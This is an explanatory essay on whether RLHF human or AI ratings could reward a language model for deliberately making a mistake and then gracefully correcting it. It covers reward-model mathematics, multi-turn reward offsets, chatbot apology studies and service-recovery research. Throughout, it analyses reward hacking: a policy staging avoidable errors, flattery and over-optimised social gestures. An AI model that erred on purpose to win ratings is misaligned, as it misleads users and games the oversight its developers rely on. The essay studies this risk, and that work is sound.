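# Whether human preference ratings reward graceful recovery over being right the first time

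## How ratings train a model, and what the question asks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare or score a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they preferred. Developers use it because many of the qualities they want, such as clarity or tact, have no formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal. The method can also teach preferences that nobody intended, and one suspected case concerns mistakes. People may like a speaker who makes a mistake, admits it and corrects it. If they rate such answers above ones that were right from the start, training could teach a model to make mistakes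 on purpose.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. It might reply, "The capital of Australia is Canberra. It is a question that catches many people out, because Sydney is the largest city, but Canberra is the capital." Or it might reply, "The capital of Australia is Sydney. Oh, I'm so sorry, that was entirely my own mistake! Sydney is the largest city, but Canberra is the capital." Both replies are 26 words long and give the reader the same two facts. The first is a right-first answer, meaning one that is correct from the start. The second is a corrected error, meaning a visible mistake that the same speaker then acknowledges and fixes.

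A rater could prefer either reply. The Canberra reply never misleads the reader, even for a sentence. The Sydney reply is warmer, and a generous rater may take the correction as a sign that the model checks its answers.

### From a rating to a trained model

A rater is anyone who scores or compares AI answers, whether a paid annotator or a user pressing a thumbs-up button. In the standard procedure, the rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. Raters compare answers because, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. He adds that the winning answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. Developers can give raters written instructions to weigh truthfulness, as OpenAI did for its early model InstructGPT, according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*. But they usually reduce even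 a graded judgement to a winner and a loser before training on it.

Raters cannot read everything a model writes during training, so developers fit a stand-in. This reward model is a language model with one extra output, a number that it attaches to any answer. The link between numbers and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that answer A beats answer B is the logistic function, σ, of the difference in their rewards:

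P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Say the reward model gives the Sydney reply 1.4 and the Canberra reply 1.0. The logistic function of the 0.4 difference is about 0.60, so the model predicts that raters will pick the Sydney reply in about 60 of 100 comparisons. Rewards of 11.4 and 11.0 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2*. A developer can therefore learn very little from a single reward.

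Fitting the reward model works in the other direction, from choices to rewards. For each comparison the model incurs a loss of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when it scores the chosen reply well above the rejected one. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. If 60 raters in 100 chose the Sydney reply, the average loss for that pair is lowest when the Sydney reply's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Lambert stresses that this single reward reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the rater's culture and the design of the interface. A charming apology can therefore raise a reply's reward by more than a false sentence lowers it.

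The last stage trains the policy, meaning the language model itself, seen as a rule for choosing its next words. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score highly. The algorithm maximises this quantity:

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence term measures how far the policy's output has drifted from that of the model it started as, and β controls how strongly training penalizes that drift. Lambert notes that the reward usually applies to the whole response, not to each word, so a reply that errs in its first sentence and recovers in the next gets a single score.

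### Three claims and one definition

Three claims about the Sydney reply are easy to confuse. The weakest is that raters score it higher than an uncorrected error, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney." A stronger claim is that they score it as highly as the Canberra reply. The strongest is that they score it higher than the Canberra reply. The ratings would reward a model for making the mistake only if this last claim were true.

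Evidence that people prefer a corrected error to an uncorrected one doesn't show whether they prefer it to an answer that was right the first time. Suppose raters choose the corrected error over the uncorrected one 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2. The right-first answer could have a reward 1.0 higher than the corrected error, and raters would then choose it 73% of the time. The two could also have equal rewards, or the right-first answer could be 0.4 lower and lose 60% of its comparisons. The 90% figure is compatible with all three cases, so a finding that users like chatbots to admit their errors is not evidence that users like the errors.

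Equal scores would be a lesser problem than a higher score for the Sydney reply. With equal scores, the reward would neither encourage nor discourage avoidable mistakes, and the outcome would depend on other things, such as how often the starting model errs.

The recovery premium is how much higher raters score a corrected error than an answer that was right the first time, when both have the same final content and length. If raters score each answer separately, the premium is the difference between the two average scores. If they choose between the two answers and pick the corrected error with probability p, the premium on the reward scale is log(p / (1 − p)), which is about 0.41 when p is 0.6, zero when p is 0.5, and about −1.0 when p is 0.27. A negative premium means that raters penalize the mistake even after the speaker corrects it.

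The definition needs both conditions to rule out other reasons for preferring a corrected reply. Corrections often add information, such as the remark about Sydney's size, and a rater may value that information regardless of how it was introduced. Corrections also make replies longer, and Lambert lists verbosity among the common biases in preference data. If the Canberra reply stopped after its first sentence, raters might prefer the Sydney reply just because it was longer.

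Warmth is harder to control for, because the Sydney reply contains an apology and the Canberra reply has nothing equivalent. A rater who picks Sydney may just like friendly prose. Another reply, equally friendly but correct throughout, would help show whether raters are responding to the friendliness or the recovery. If they liked it as much as the Sydney reply, a model could get the same ratings without making the error.

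### The worry as an argument

Marketing researchers have long disputed a similar claim about customers, the service recovery paradox, on which people are more satisfied after a failure handled very well than after no failure. Carrying the idea over to AI training takes four premises:

1. Comparison: the rating setup can compare a corrected error with a right-first answer.
2. Preference: raters score the corrected error higher.
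3. Inheritance: the reward model picks up that preference.
4. Exploitation: training can find the preference and exploit it, so that the policy produces staged errors, mistakes it makes although it could have answered correctly.

The argument as written uses all four, but some are easier to replace than others. The obvious way for a reward to favour corrected errors is for raters to prefer them and the reward model to inherit that preference, but there are other ways. A reward model might learn, from cases where an apology was due, that apologetic wording goes with winning answers. It might then score that wording highly even where an answer that was right the first time was available, and so favour a mistake that raters never preferred.

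Many teams also replace the human rater with an AI judge, a language model that compares or scores answers, and AI judges have biases that don't come from human raters. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that phrases that mimic reasoning sway judges designed to reason before they answer. A visible self-correction could well contain such phrases. Training can also skip the reward model. Lambert mentions Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, an algorithm that trains directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels.

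Comparison and exploitation have no such substitutes. For comparison, the scored text must include the mistake, and the reply containing it must compete with one that was right the first time. Otherwise the reward cannot favour erring and recovering over being right. The two replies need not appear side by side, since a reward model places separately rated answers on one scale. Exploitation fails if the policy never samples an error followed by an apology, or if the extra reward is too small to outweigh the KL penalty for changing its behaviour. In either case, even a real preference among raters has no effect on what the policy does.

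### What experiments have measured

No published experiment appears to measure the recovery premium among RLHF raters. Running one would not be difficult. With matched pairs like the Canberra and Sydney replies, about 200 independent choices would usually be enough to tell a 60% preference from an even split.

The study with the closest method is about apologies. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, catches a chatbot in an error: a stereotyped career suggestion, an invented citation or a wrong reservation time. Participants then chose between two apologies that offered the same fix. A Bradley-Terry ranking of their 1,326 choices put apologies that explained the error first, empathetic apologies that focused on its effect on Alice second, and a bare "I'm sorry" last. For the stereotyped suggestion,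 however, participants chose empathetic apologies more often than explanatory ones, and for the invented citation no difference was statistically significant.

This is close to how RLHF collects its data, and keeping the fix constant is the sort of control needed to test for the premium. The choices show that the manner of a recovery affects pairwise judgements, which makes a premium more conceivable. But every option followed the same mistake, so the choices cannot show how any of the apologies above would compare with an answer that needed none.

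Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, have the same gap in their design. They recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a sociable bot that made a false health claim, for instance that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, Drew, an expert chatbot or a web page corrected the claim. People who saw Drew correct itself rated its trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, against 4.79 with the expert and 4.76 with the web page. All three groups had seen the error, so the study can't show how these ratings compare with those for a bot that was right the first time. Sen and Lee cite earlier work by Bluvstein and colleagues that makes this comparison, in which agents that fixed their own errors struck people as more humanlike and more capable than error-free agents. However, that finding concerns people's impressions of the agents, not their preferences between answers.

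*Beyond Words* (Zhou and Hu, 2024) reports a small experiment that compared visible repair with a clean version. Users talked to three agents that drew their content from the same model. One typed fast and without changes, one hesitated, and one both hesitated and visibly edited its text. Users liked the editing agent best and the one that only hesitated least, so slower typing alone does not explain the result. Some saw the editing as a sign of intelligence. But the edits were cosmetic. The software swapped a random word for a synonym or deleted a redundant one, and the agent never had to take back a false statement.

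*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that people dislike visible repair. In the system it describes, a tiny model on a watch or a pair of glasses immediately shows the first few words of a reply, and a large model running elsewhere finishes it. When the opening is wrong, the large model has to recover where the user can see it. Fifteen participants ranked three ways of doing this, and an explicit "Correction:" came last, behind a smooth change of direction and a joke. Here too, participants only compared ways of recovering from an error.

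The same participants also compared the two-model replies with replies from the large model alone. They preferred the two-model reply in 28.0% of cases and the large model's reply in 22.7%, and called the rest a tie. On benchmark questions, the large model had to correct only 8.4% of openings of that length. At the same rate, about a dozen of the 150 pairs would have contained an error, which is far too few to determine the result, so the comparison is a poor test of whether a corrected error can match an answer that was right the first time.

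There is a closer measurement for AI judges. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) had six language models score improved answers to open-ended questions, once on their own and once with the earlier draft in view. Four judges gave slightly higher scores when they could see the draft, with the largest gain from Claude 3.5 (7.51 to 7.68). Two gave lower scores, with the largest drop from ChatGPT (5.23 to 4.94). The average change across the six was almost exactly zero. This is still a loose match with the recovery premium, because showing the draft makes the text longer, and the drafts were weaker than the final answers but not necessarily wrong. The judges are also 2024 models, several generations behind those developers can use now.

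## Which rating setups can compare a corrected mistake with a correct answer

Raters can prefer the Sydney reply to the Canberra reply only if the rating task lets them compare the two. Developers collect ratings in four main ways. Raters compare two single replies, two possible next replies in an ongoing conversation, or two whole conversations, or a user gives a thumbs-up to the only conversation they had. The mistake appears in a different place in each setup, which changes what a rater can reward.

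### Two single replies

The Canberra and Sydney replies are a pair of this kind. The rater reads both before choosing, so the comparison premise holds in full, and the rater can reward the recovery or punish the mistake.

Such pairs may be rare, though, because the policy has to make a mistake and correct it in text that the rater sees. Many current models reason before they answer, and if a model writes "Sydney" in its reasoning and corrects it there, the rater sees an ordinary answer that is right the first time. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that most reward models score the final response and ignore the reasoning. These models therefore don't reward a recovery in hidden reasoning as a recovery. Training can still change the reasoning indirectly. When they trained a model to write stories,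 the share of its reasoning traces that named the web forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model scored only the stories.

Some developers also filter their pairs in a way that would make this comparison fairer. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how Meta trained its social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, reports filtering pairs by how much the replies differ in length and number of emojis. Such a filter would tend to remove pairs that contain a Sydney reply and a one-sentence Canberra reply.

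### Two next replies after the same history

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model answers "Sydney", and the user objects. A rater then compares two possible replies, a warm apology with the right answer and a curt "Canberra, then." The rater can reward the better recovery, but both replies follow the same mistake, so the choice cannot show how either one compares with having been right the first time. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg et al., 2024) makes the more general point that such choices cover only decisions that share one conversational path.

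Raters who judge every turn don't compare a correct first answer with a corrected mistake. When the mistake appears, they compare "Canberra" with an uncorrected "Sydney", and presumably choose "Canberra". At the next turn, they compare a good recovery with a poor one. The conversation usually continues with the reply they chose, Lambert notes, so errors enter the history mainly when the rater missed them or when both replies were wrong.

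The gap also shows up in the mathematics. Write h for the history, y₁ and y₂ for the two replies, and r(h, y) for the reward. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts choices from the difference r(h, y₁) − r(h, y₂). Now add any function of the history, f(h), to every reward:

r′(h, y) = r(h, y) + f(h)

r′(h, y₁) − r′(h, y₂) = r(h, y₁) + f(h) − r(h, y₂) − f(h) = r(h, y₁) − r(h, y₂)

A reward model could add 100 points to every reply in conversations that contain an error, or subtract 100, and fit the ratings equally well. Raters compare replies to the same conversation, so the change cancels out. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, states this as a lemma and calls it a well-known under-specification problem. A developer who has only these comparisons therefore has no evidence on whether a conversation with an error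 is worth more or less than one without.

As long as the history is fixed, this does no harm. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has the form

π(y | h) = π_ref(y | h) · exp(r(h, y) / β) / Z(h)

where π_ref is the model before training and Z(h) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding f(h) multiplies the exponential by exp(f(h)/β) for every reply. It multiplies Z(h) by the same factor, so the probabilities do not move. Put less formally, the policy receives the history ready-made, and a bonus that every possible reply earns gives no reason to write one reply over another.

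There is a small exception, because Meta also builds training sets by sampling several replies to each history and keeping the best one if its score passes a threshold. A bonus for histories that contain an error would let more replies to those histories pass, so the training set would contain more recoveries. It still would not contain more mistakes for the model to learn, provided that training covers only the final reply.

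### When the policy writes its own history

In multi-turn RLHF, the policy answers, a simulated user responds, the policy answers again, and the training reward is the sum or average over turns. The first answer is now part of the history for the second, so the term f(h), which made no difference before, depends on the first answer.

If the reward model gives "Canberra" 1.0 and an uncorrected "Sydney" −1.0 in the first turn, it predicts that 88% of raters choose "Canberra". In the second turn, a good follow-up to the right answer scores 0.5. After the error, a graceful recovery scores 1.5 and a curt one −0.5, so the model predicts that 88% of raters choose the graceful one. The conversation with the right answer totals 1.5, and the one with the error and graceful recovery totals 0.5. If f(h) is then set to 2.0 for histories that contain an error, the graceful recovery scores 3.5 and the curt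 one 1.5. The gap is still 2.0 and every prediction is the same, but the conversation with the error now has the higher total, 2.5 to 1.5.

| | Right first, then a good follow-up | Error, then a graceful recovery |
|---|---|---|
| First turn | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Second turn, no added term | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| **Total, no added term** | **1.5** | **0.5** |
| Second turn, 2.0 added after errors | 0.5 | 3.5 |
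| **Total, 2.0 added after errors** | **1.5** | **2.5** |

Any added term above 1.0 makes a corrected mistake score higher than a correct first answer. The raters in this example never preferred a mistake, since they chose the right answer in the first turn and the better apology in the second. The incentive to err came from the added term, which their choices did not determine.

Reward model scores generally depend on the prompt as well as the reply. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much of the variation in scores lay between prompts rather than between replies to the same prompt. The share was 34% to 64% for six reward models, three of them trained on pairwise choices, and about zero for human ratings of the same material. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that Meta's reward models gave systematically lower scores to longer conversations. If that held elsewhere,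 conversations with staged errors would tend to score lower, because the error, objection and correction add length.

The offsets do contain some real information about which prompts have good replies. On a different dataset, where human ratings did vary between prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each of the six models to pick the best replies across many prompts. Removing an estimate of the prompt's average score made the selection worse every time, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Neither paper measured the offset relevant here, which is the one for histories that contain an error.

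The usual way of training chat models avoids the problem by ignoring reward from later turns. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) observe that developers of systems such as ChatGPT did this by treating each turn as a separate one-step choice, a decision they call unexplained. A useful side effect is that the wrong answer "Sydney" is judged in its own turn, where it loses to the correct answer.

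Their alternative is to read the learned scores as regret, meaning how far each reply falls short of the best one available at that point. The best reply to any history then scores 0. In the example, "Canberra", the good follow-up and the graceful recovery all score 0, and "Sydney" scores −2.0. The conversation with the error therefore totals −2.0 however good the apology is, because a recovery can prevent further losses but can't reverse the first one.

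This would remove the incentive if raters judge by regret. Knox and colleagues advise against forcing the scores into this form by hand, because that could change the best policy if raters judge by accumulated reward instead. Their experiments used simulated preferences in small grid worlds, which are very different from chat, but one finding is still suggestive. When the learned scores around a loop added up to more than zero, the best policy under those scores was to circle forever and never finish. A rough equivalent in chat would be repeatedly making mistakes and apologising, if the scores for each round added up to more than zero.

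### Two whole conversations

If the rater compares complete conversations, the added term no longer cancels, because it appears in only one of the two totals. With no added term, the example predicts that 73% of raters will choose the conversation that was right from the start, compared with 27% if 2.0 is added after errors. With enough ratings of such pairs, a developer could tell which prediction is correct. Raters in this setup can reward the recovery, but they can also penalize the original mistake.

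The remaining ambiguity in the reward affects neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, as long as both conversations start from the same point and run to the end. *From r to Q* (2024) explains that a reward model may add a bonus for entering a state if it subtracts the same bonus on leaving, so these amounts cancel over a whole conversation.

Shani and colleagues favour whole-conversation feedback because a turn that looks poor can turn out well. A chatbot that asks for more details seems less helpful at first than one that answers immediately, but its eventual answer can be better. A seller who opens with too high a price may be following a sound strategy. A staged error also makes the conversation look worse early on and better later, so a method that can find these useful strategies could also find the strategy of staging errors.

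In the main experiment, a teacher model taught a topic to a simulated student, and Google's Gemini Ultra chose the better conversation. With the larger of two model sizes, standard RLHF on whole conversations beat RLHF on single turns in 82% of comparisons, and a new algorithm beat single-turn RLHF in 95%. With the smaller model, the figures were 55% and 72%. Whole conversations evidently contained information that single turns lacked. The experiment doesn't show whether people like recoveries, because a language model made all the choices.

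### A reaction to the only conversation the user had

Users who press a thumbs-up button usually rate one reply without comparing it to another. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained at Meta on a similar signal, the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can attach to a chatbot's message. The model uses up to ten turns of history to predict whether the latest reply got a heart. Because it makes this prediction for a single reply, adding a constant to the reply's score changes the prediction, so the data determine how replies after errors score. If apologies get more hearts than plain correct answers, the reward model can learn to score them higher.

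But the hearts come from different users asking different questions, so the replies being compared aren't matched. Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart, and users often gave one to end a conversation warmly. Someone who asks for a country's capital and gets it has little reason to react, while a charming apology may prompt a reaction. A difference in hearts could therefore reflect what prompts people to react more than which answer they would choose.

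When Han and colleagues optimised a chatbot for hearts, live users gave 9.7% more of them with the new reward at a weight of 0.1, and 28% more at 0.3. The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, and over-optimisation produced repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" These lines are social gestures that add nothing to the answer, which makes it a little more plausible that apologies could earn hearts too.

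*CharacterFlywheel* lists several related problems with thumbs-up data. Users often leave an early clarifying question unrated and give the thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. They also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and models trained on the data put too much weight on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns. The first two habits could favor a corrected error. If users leave the error unrated and give the correction a thumbs-up, the data will contain a positive rating for the recovery but no negative rating for the mistake.

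### Judging one option or two

People can value the same option differently when they see it alone than when they see it beside another. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw just one offered $24 on average for the intact dictionary and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact dictionary and $27 for the torn one. Hsee's explanation is that a torn cover is easy to judge on its own, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see the alternative.

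A second experiment, in Hsee's *Less Is Better* (1998), is closer to the case of a repaired mistake. One dinner set had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus 16 more, nine of them broken. People who saw only one set valued the smaller at $33 and the larger at $23, although the larger had more usable pieces. People who saw both valued the smaller at $30 and the larger at $32. In *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein and colleagues replicated a related effect with thousands of participants: people shown only one gift find a $45 scarf more generous than a $55 coat.

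Applied to AI answers, this predicts fairly clearly that showing raters both replies side by side should lower any recovery premium. A user who asks for the capital of Australia may not be able to tell that "Canberra" is right when it is the only reply they see. If they also see the reply that says Sydney before correcting itself to Canberra, they can tell that the direct answer was right from the start and that the mistake was avoidable.

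It is less clear whether raters who see one reply at a time will favour a corrected mistake. Without a comparison, an apology is easy to notice and like, while correctness is not. But an admitted mistake is also easy to notice, and Hsee's participants marked down items with visible flaws such as a torn cover or a broken saucer. Rating replies separately removes one obstacle to corrected mistakes scoring higher than correct answers, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

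For longer conversations, timing may matter too. According to the peak-end rule, people remember an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its last one, and largely neglect how long it lasted. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 men hold a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a longer version, the men kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. Asked which version to repeat, 22 of the men chose the longer one. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) found the same pattern in a randomised trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, who remembered the procedure as less unpleasant when doctors added a milder final stretch.

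Later tests of the peak-end rule have had mixed results. Kemp, Burt and Furneaux (2008) followed students through their holidays and found that the rule did not predict especially well how happy they remembered being. Tully and Meyvis (2016), in *Questioning the End Effect*, found across several experiments that endings do not inherently get extra weight in memories of pleasant and unpleasant experiences. A meta-analysis by Alaybek and colleagues (2022) supported the rule overall, but the peak and end predicted people's judgements only about as well as the average of all the moments.

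Even if the peak-end rule holds, it does not always favour a recovery. Suppose a user would rate three moments of a conversation without errors at 7, 7 and 7 out of 10, and three moments of one with an error at 7, 3 and 9. The averages across all three moments are 7 and 6.3. Under the rule, which averages only the peak and the end, the first conversation scores 7. The second scores 9 if the peak is the apology, but 6 if the peak is the moment when the user noticed the mistake. The result depends on which of the two the user experienced more strongly, and that will differ between a wrong capital city and a wrong drug dose.

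These findings suggest that a premium for recovery is least likely when raters compare two single replies side by side, and most likely when a user reacts to one finished conversation. The second setup is also the closest to a customer survey, in which a hotel guest rates the stay they had without seeing one in which nothing went wrong. Comparisons of whole conversations fall somewhere between the two. The rater sees the alternative but judges after reading both endings, and probably feels the error and the apology less from a transcript than the user did.

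### What developers do

Published accounts from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe comparisons between possible next replies in a conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that annotators at Meta either read a finished history and judge the latest reply or chat live and judge the replies at every turn. Training then keeps the histories fixed and changes only the final response. *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech model trained with a reward model that compares the policy's reply with a reference reply to the same dialogue.

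User feedback has a more limited role. Han and colleagues trained on it directly, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. After a failed experiment, the *CharacterFlywheel* team judged it unsuitable for direct training. They now use it only as an additional score when ranking sampled replies, partly because it led to the kind of flattery that made OpenAI withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

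It is hard to tell how far this represents the largest developers. Lambert calls collecting human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown.

Researchers are increasingly using rewards for whole conversations, and the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes a range of methods for optimising complete conversations. Baldo and colleagues tried a version for a counselling chatbot that combines the two elements of the example above. They trained a reward model on pairwise preferences based on clinical psychologists' annotations. The chatbot then wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient and was rewarded with the average score of those replies.

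Training compared conversations that began from the same history, so any offset for that history cancelled out, but offsets for the later histories that the policy helped to write did not. The reward kept rising while scores on an outside counselling benchmark rose and then fell. Training on single turns had produced the same pattern and some of the same bad habits, such as asking several questions in one reply, so the result does not show that the later offsets caused this. Letting the reward model see the policy's earlier replies was not enough to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model.

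## What research on service failures found

The service recovery paradox is the claim that an excellent recovery leaves customers happier than if nothing had gone wrong. Marketing researchers have tested it for more than thirty years by asking customers to rate hotels, banks and restaurants after staff fixed a problem. Their results are the largest body of evidence on whether people prefer a corrected mistake to none. On average, the results point to a small gain in satisfaction, due mainly to the hotel results, and no gain in customers' intention to return.

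### Where the claim came from

The idea reached managers through "The Profitable Art of Service Recovery", a 1990 *Harvard Business Review* article by Christopher Hart, James Heskett and Earl Sasser. They wrote that a good recovery can "create more goodwill than if things had gone smoothly in the first place". *An Empirical Examination of the Moderators of the Service Recovery Paradox* (Magnini, 2004) retells one of their stories, about tourists flying from New York to a Club Med resort in Cancún. The plane left six hours late, made two unplanned stops, ran out of food and landed so hard at two in the morning that oxygen masks fell from the ceiling. The resort's manager, Silvio Bortoli, met the passengers at the airport with half his staff, snacks and music, then gave them a banquet with champagne and a mariachi band. Hart and his co-authors concluded that the guests had a better time than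 if the flight had gone to plan.

The story is a poor match for a corrected error. The trouble happened on the plane, so the guests may have credited Bortoli with fixing someone else's failure, whereas in the Sydney reply the assistant apologises for its own. The guests also got a party they might not have had if they had arrived on time.

Michael McCollough and Sundar Bharadwaj coined the term "service recovery paradox" in 1992 for cases where a customer is more satisfied after a failure than before it. By 1997, Philip Kotler's marketing textbook included the claim that customers whose complaints a firm resolves often become more loyal than customers who never had a complaint.

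Much of the early support was indirect. Magnini lists 17 works in favour of the paradox, but five are purely conceptual, including the two that introduced the idea. The other 12 include a 1990 study by Bitner, Booms and Tetreault, who analysed 700 incidents that customers of airlines, hotels and restaurants remembered. About a quarter of the satisfying incidents involved an employee's response to a failure. People evidently remember good recoveries, but the study can't show that they prefer them to uneventful service, because hardly anyone would report uneventful service as a memorable incident.

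### Why a recovery might leave people happier

De Matos, Henrique and Rossi (2007), in *Service Recovery Paradox*, describe three mechanisms that could produce the effect. In the best known, customers judge a service by comparing what they got with what they expected, and a recovery can exceed their expectations. A guest who has a smooth check-in usually gets only what they expected. But a guest whose booking the hotel has lost may expect a grudging apology and a long wait, and be delighted by an immediate upgrade.

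The failure lowers the guest's expectations, but it also disappoints them. Suppose the guest expected a 7 and got a 2, then expected a 3 from the recovery and got an 8. The gaps of −5 and +5 cancel if the guest weights them equally. The theory therefore allows a paradox without guaranteeing one. It also implies that an ordinary recovery isn't enough, because most customers expect some redress, and that a bad recovery disappoints them a second time.

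This mechanism seems to need a pause in which the customer forms an expectation about the recovery. The Sydney reply has no such pause, since the apology comes straight after the mistake. A conversation in which the user objects and then waits for the chatbot's response fits the mechanism better.

The attention mechanism comes from script theory. Customers know the usual order of events in a restaurant or at a hotel desk, so they watch the staff more closely when something breaks that routine. The recovery then affects their final judgement more than the ordinary parts of the service do. A correction in a chatbot's reply may stand out in the same way. But closer attention also makes a clumsy recovery look worse, and it may make readers more likely to remember the mistake.

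The remaining mechanism is trust. A failure shakes a customer's confidence, and a good repair is evidence that the firm is able and willing to fix problems. Similarly, the generous rater takes the Sydney reply's correction as a sign that the model checks its answers. But in the one direct test that de Matos and colleagues found, Kau and Loh (2006) reported that customers satisfied from the start trusted the firm more than customers who had complained and were satisfied with the outcome.

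### The 2007 meta-analysis

By 2007 the published results conflicted, so de Matos and colleagues combined them. They found 333 works on service failure and recovery, of which only 21 tested the paradox with data. These contained 24 separate samples. For each sample, they took the average score after a failure with a strong recovery, subtracted the average score without a failure, and divided by the standard deviation. They then converted the result to a correlation, r, which is positive when the recovery scores higher. They left out one very large sample, and the others gave these averages:

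| Outcome | Samples | People | r | 95% interval | Chance that a recovered customer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 18 | 7,502 | .125 | .032 to .217 | 57% |
| Intention to buy again | 12 | 7,788 | −.072 | −.143 to −.002 | 46% |
| Word of mouth | 6 | 672 | −.080 | −.227 to .066 | 45% |
| Corporate image | 2 | 762 | −.084 | −.282 to .113 | 45% |

The percentages in the last column are a conversion of r. For satisfaction, the first step turns the correlation into d, the difference between the two averages in standard deviations:

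d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.25 / 0.992 ≈ 0.25

The second step gives the chance that a randomly chosen recovered customer is more satisfied than a randomly chosen untroubled one, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

P = Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.178) ≈ 0.57

The calculation assumes that satisfaction follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and that the two customers are independent. The formula for d also assumes groups of equal size. The actual groups averaged 57 recovered and 401 untroubled customers, but de Matos and colleagues report almost the same d, 0.251. The chance ranges from 52% to 62% across the interval for r.

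If 57% of raters chose a corrected error over an answer that was right the first time, the corrected error would score higher on the reward scale by log(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28. But the 57% comes from customers who each judged only their own experience, so it may not apply to raters who see both replies side by side.

De Matos and colleagues report a non-significant result for repurchase, with a p-value of .068, but their interval from −.143 to −.002 excludes zero, which would normally mean a p-value below .05. Elsewhere in the paper the upper end appears as +.002. They probably used different distributions for the p-values and the intervals. The p-values for both satisfaction and repurchase match a t-test, which allows for the small number of samples, while the intervals match the normal distribution, which does not. A t-based interval for repurchase would run from about −.15 to .01. The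 data therefore suggest, but do not establish, that customers are less willing to return after a recovered failure.

### How much depends on hotels and one excluded study

Effects on satisfaction varied widely across samples, from −.450 to .595. Much of the variation was due to the type of business, and the paradox would almost disappear without the hotels. Four hotel samples averaged .495, five restaurant samples averaged .044, and nine samples from other services averaged −.057. By the same conversion, a hotel guest whose problem was fixed is more satisfied than one who had no problem 79% of the time, compared with 52% for restaurants and 47% for other services.

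De Matos and colleagues suggest that hotel guests can't easily go elsewhere mid-trip, so they are more likely to ask for a remedy and get one. A hotel stay also involves many encounters with staff. Someone who asks a chatbot to name a country's capital, by contrast, can leave at once and may never see how the model would have recovered from a mistake.

Studies with more reliable satisfaction scales found weaker effects, with a correlation of −.62 between reliability and effect size. The effect averaged .184 in student samples and .060 in other samples, although that difference could be chance. Both patterns suggest that better studies would find a smaller paradox. However, the four studies large enough to have a reasonable chance of detecting an effect of this size averaged .334, which suggests the opposite.

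But De Matos and colleagues excluded the largest study as an outlier and gave its result in a note. In that study, published in 2003, Haemoon Oh compared 30,905 customers who had experienced a recovery with 17,278 who had not experienced a failure. The customers who had experienced a recovery were less satisfied, with a correlation of −.149. Including the study would have changed the average for satisfaction from .125 to −.135, and the 57% would have become 42%.

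There was a sound reason to worry about including Oh's study. Under the weighting scheme used, it had a weight of 11,053, against an average of 23 for the others, so it would have supplied about 96% of the total weight and largely determined the average. But leaving it out gives the largest test of the paradox no influence at all. If every sample counts equally, the average is .031 without Oh's study and about .02 with it, so the exclusion hardly matters and the paradox nearly disappears either way.

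### Why individual studies disagree

Two pairs of experiments show that the result depends on the comparison. Smith and Bolton (1998), in *An experimental investigation of customer reactions to service failure and recovery encounters*, asked customers to imagine a failure and a recovery at a business they had recently visited. They compared each person's satisfaction before and after, and found that an excellent recovery could raise both satisfaction and the intention to return. They also warned that treating failures as opportunities to impress people carries substantial risks. McCollough, Berry and Yadav (2000) instead compared people who experienced a recovery with a separate group who experienced no failure, and neither of their two studies supported the service recovery paradox.

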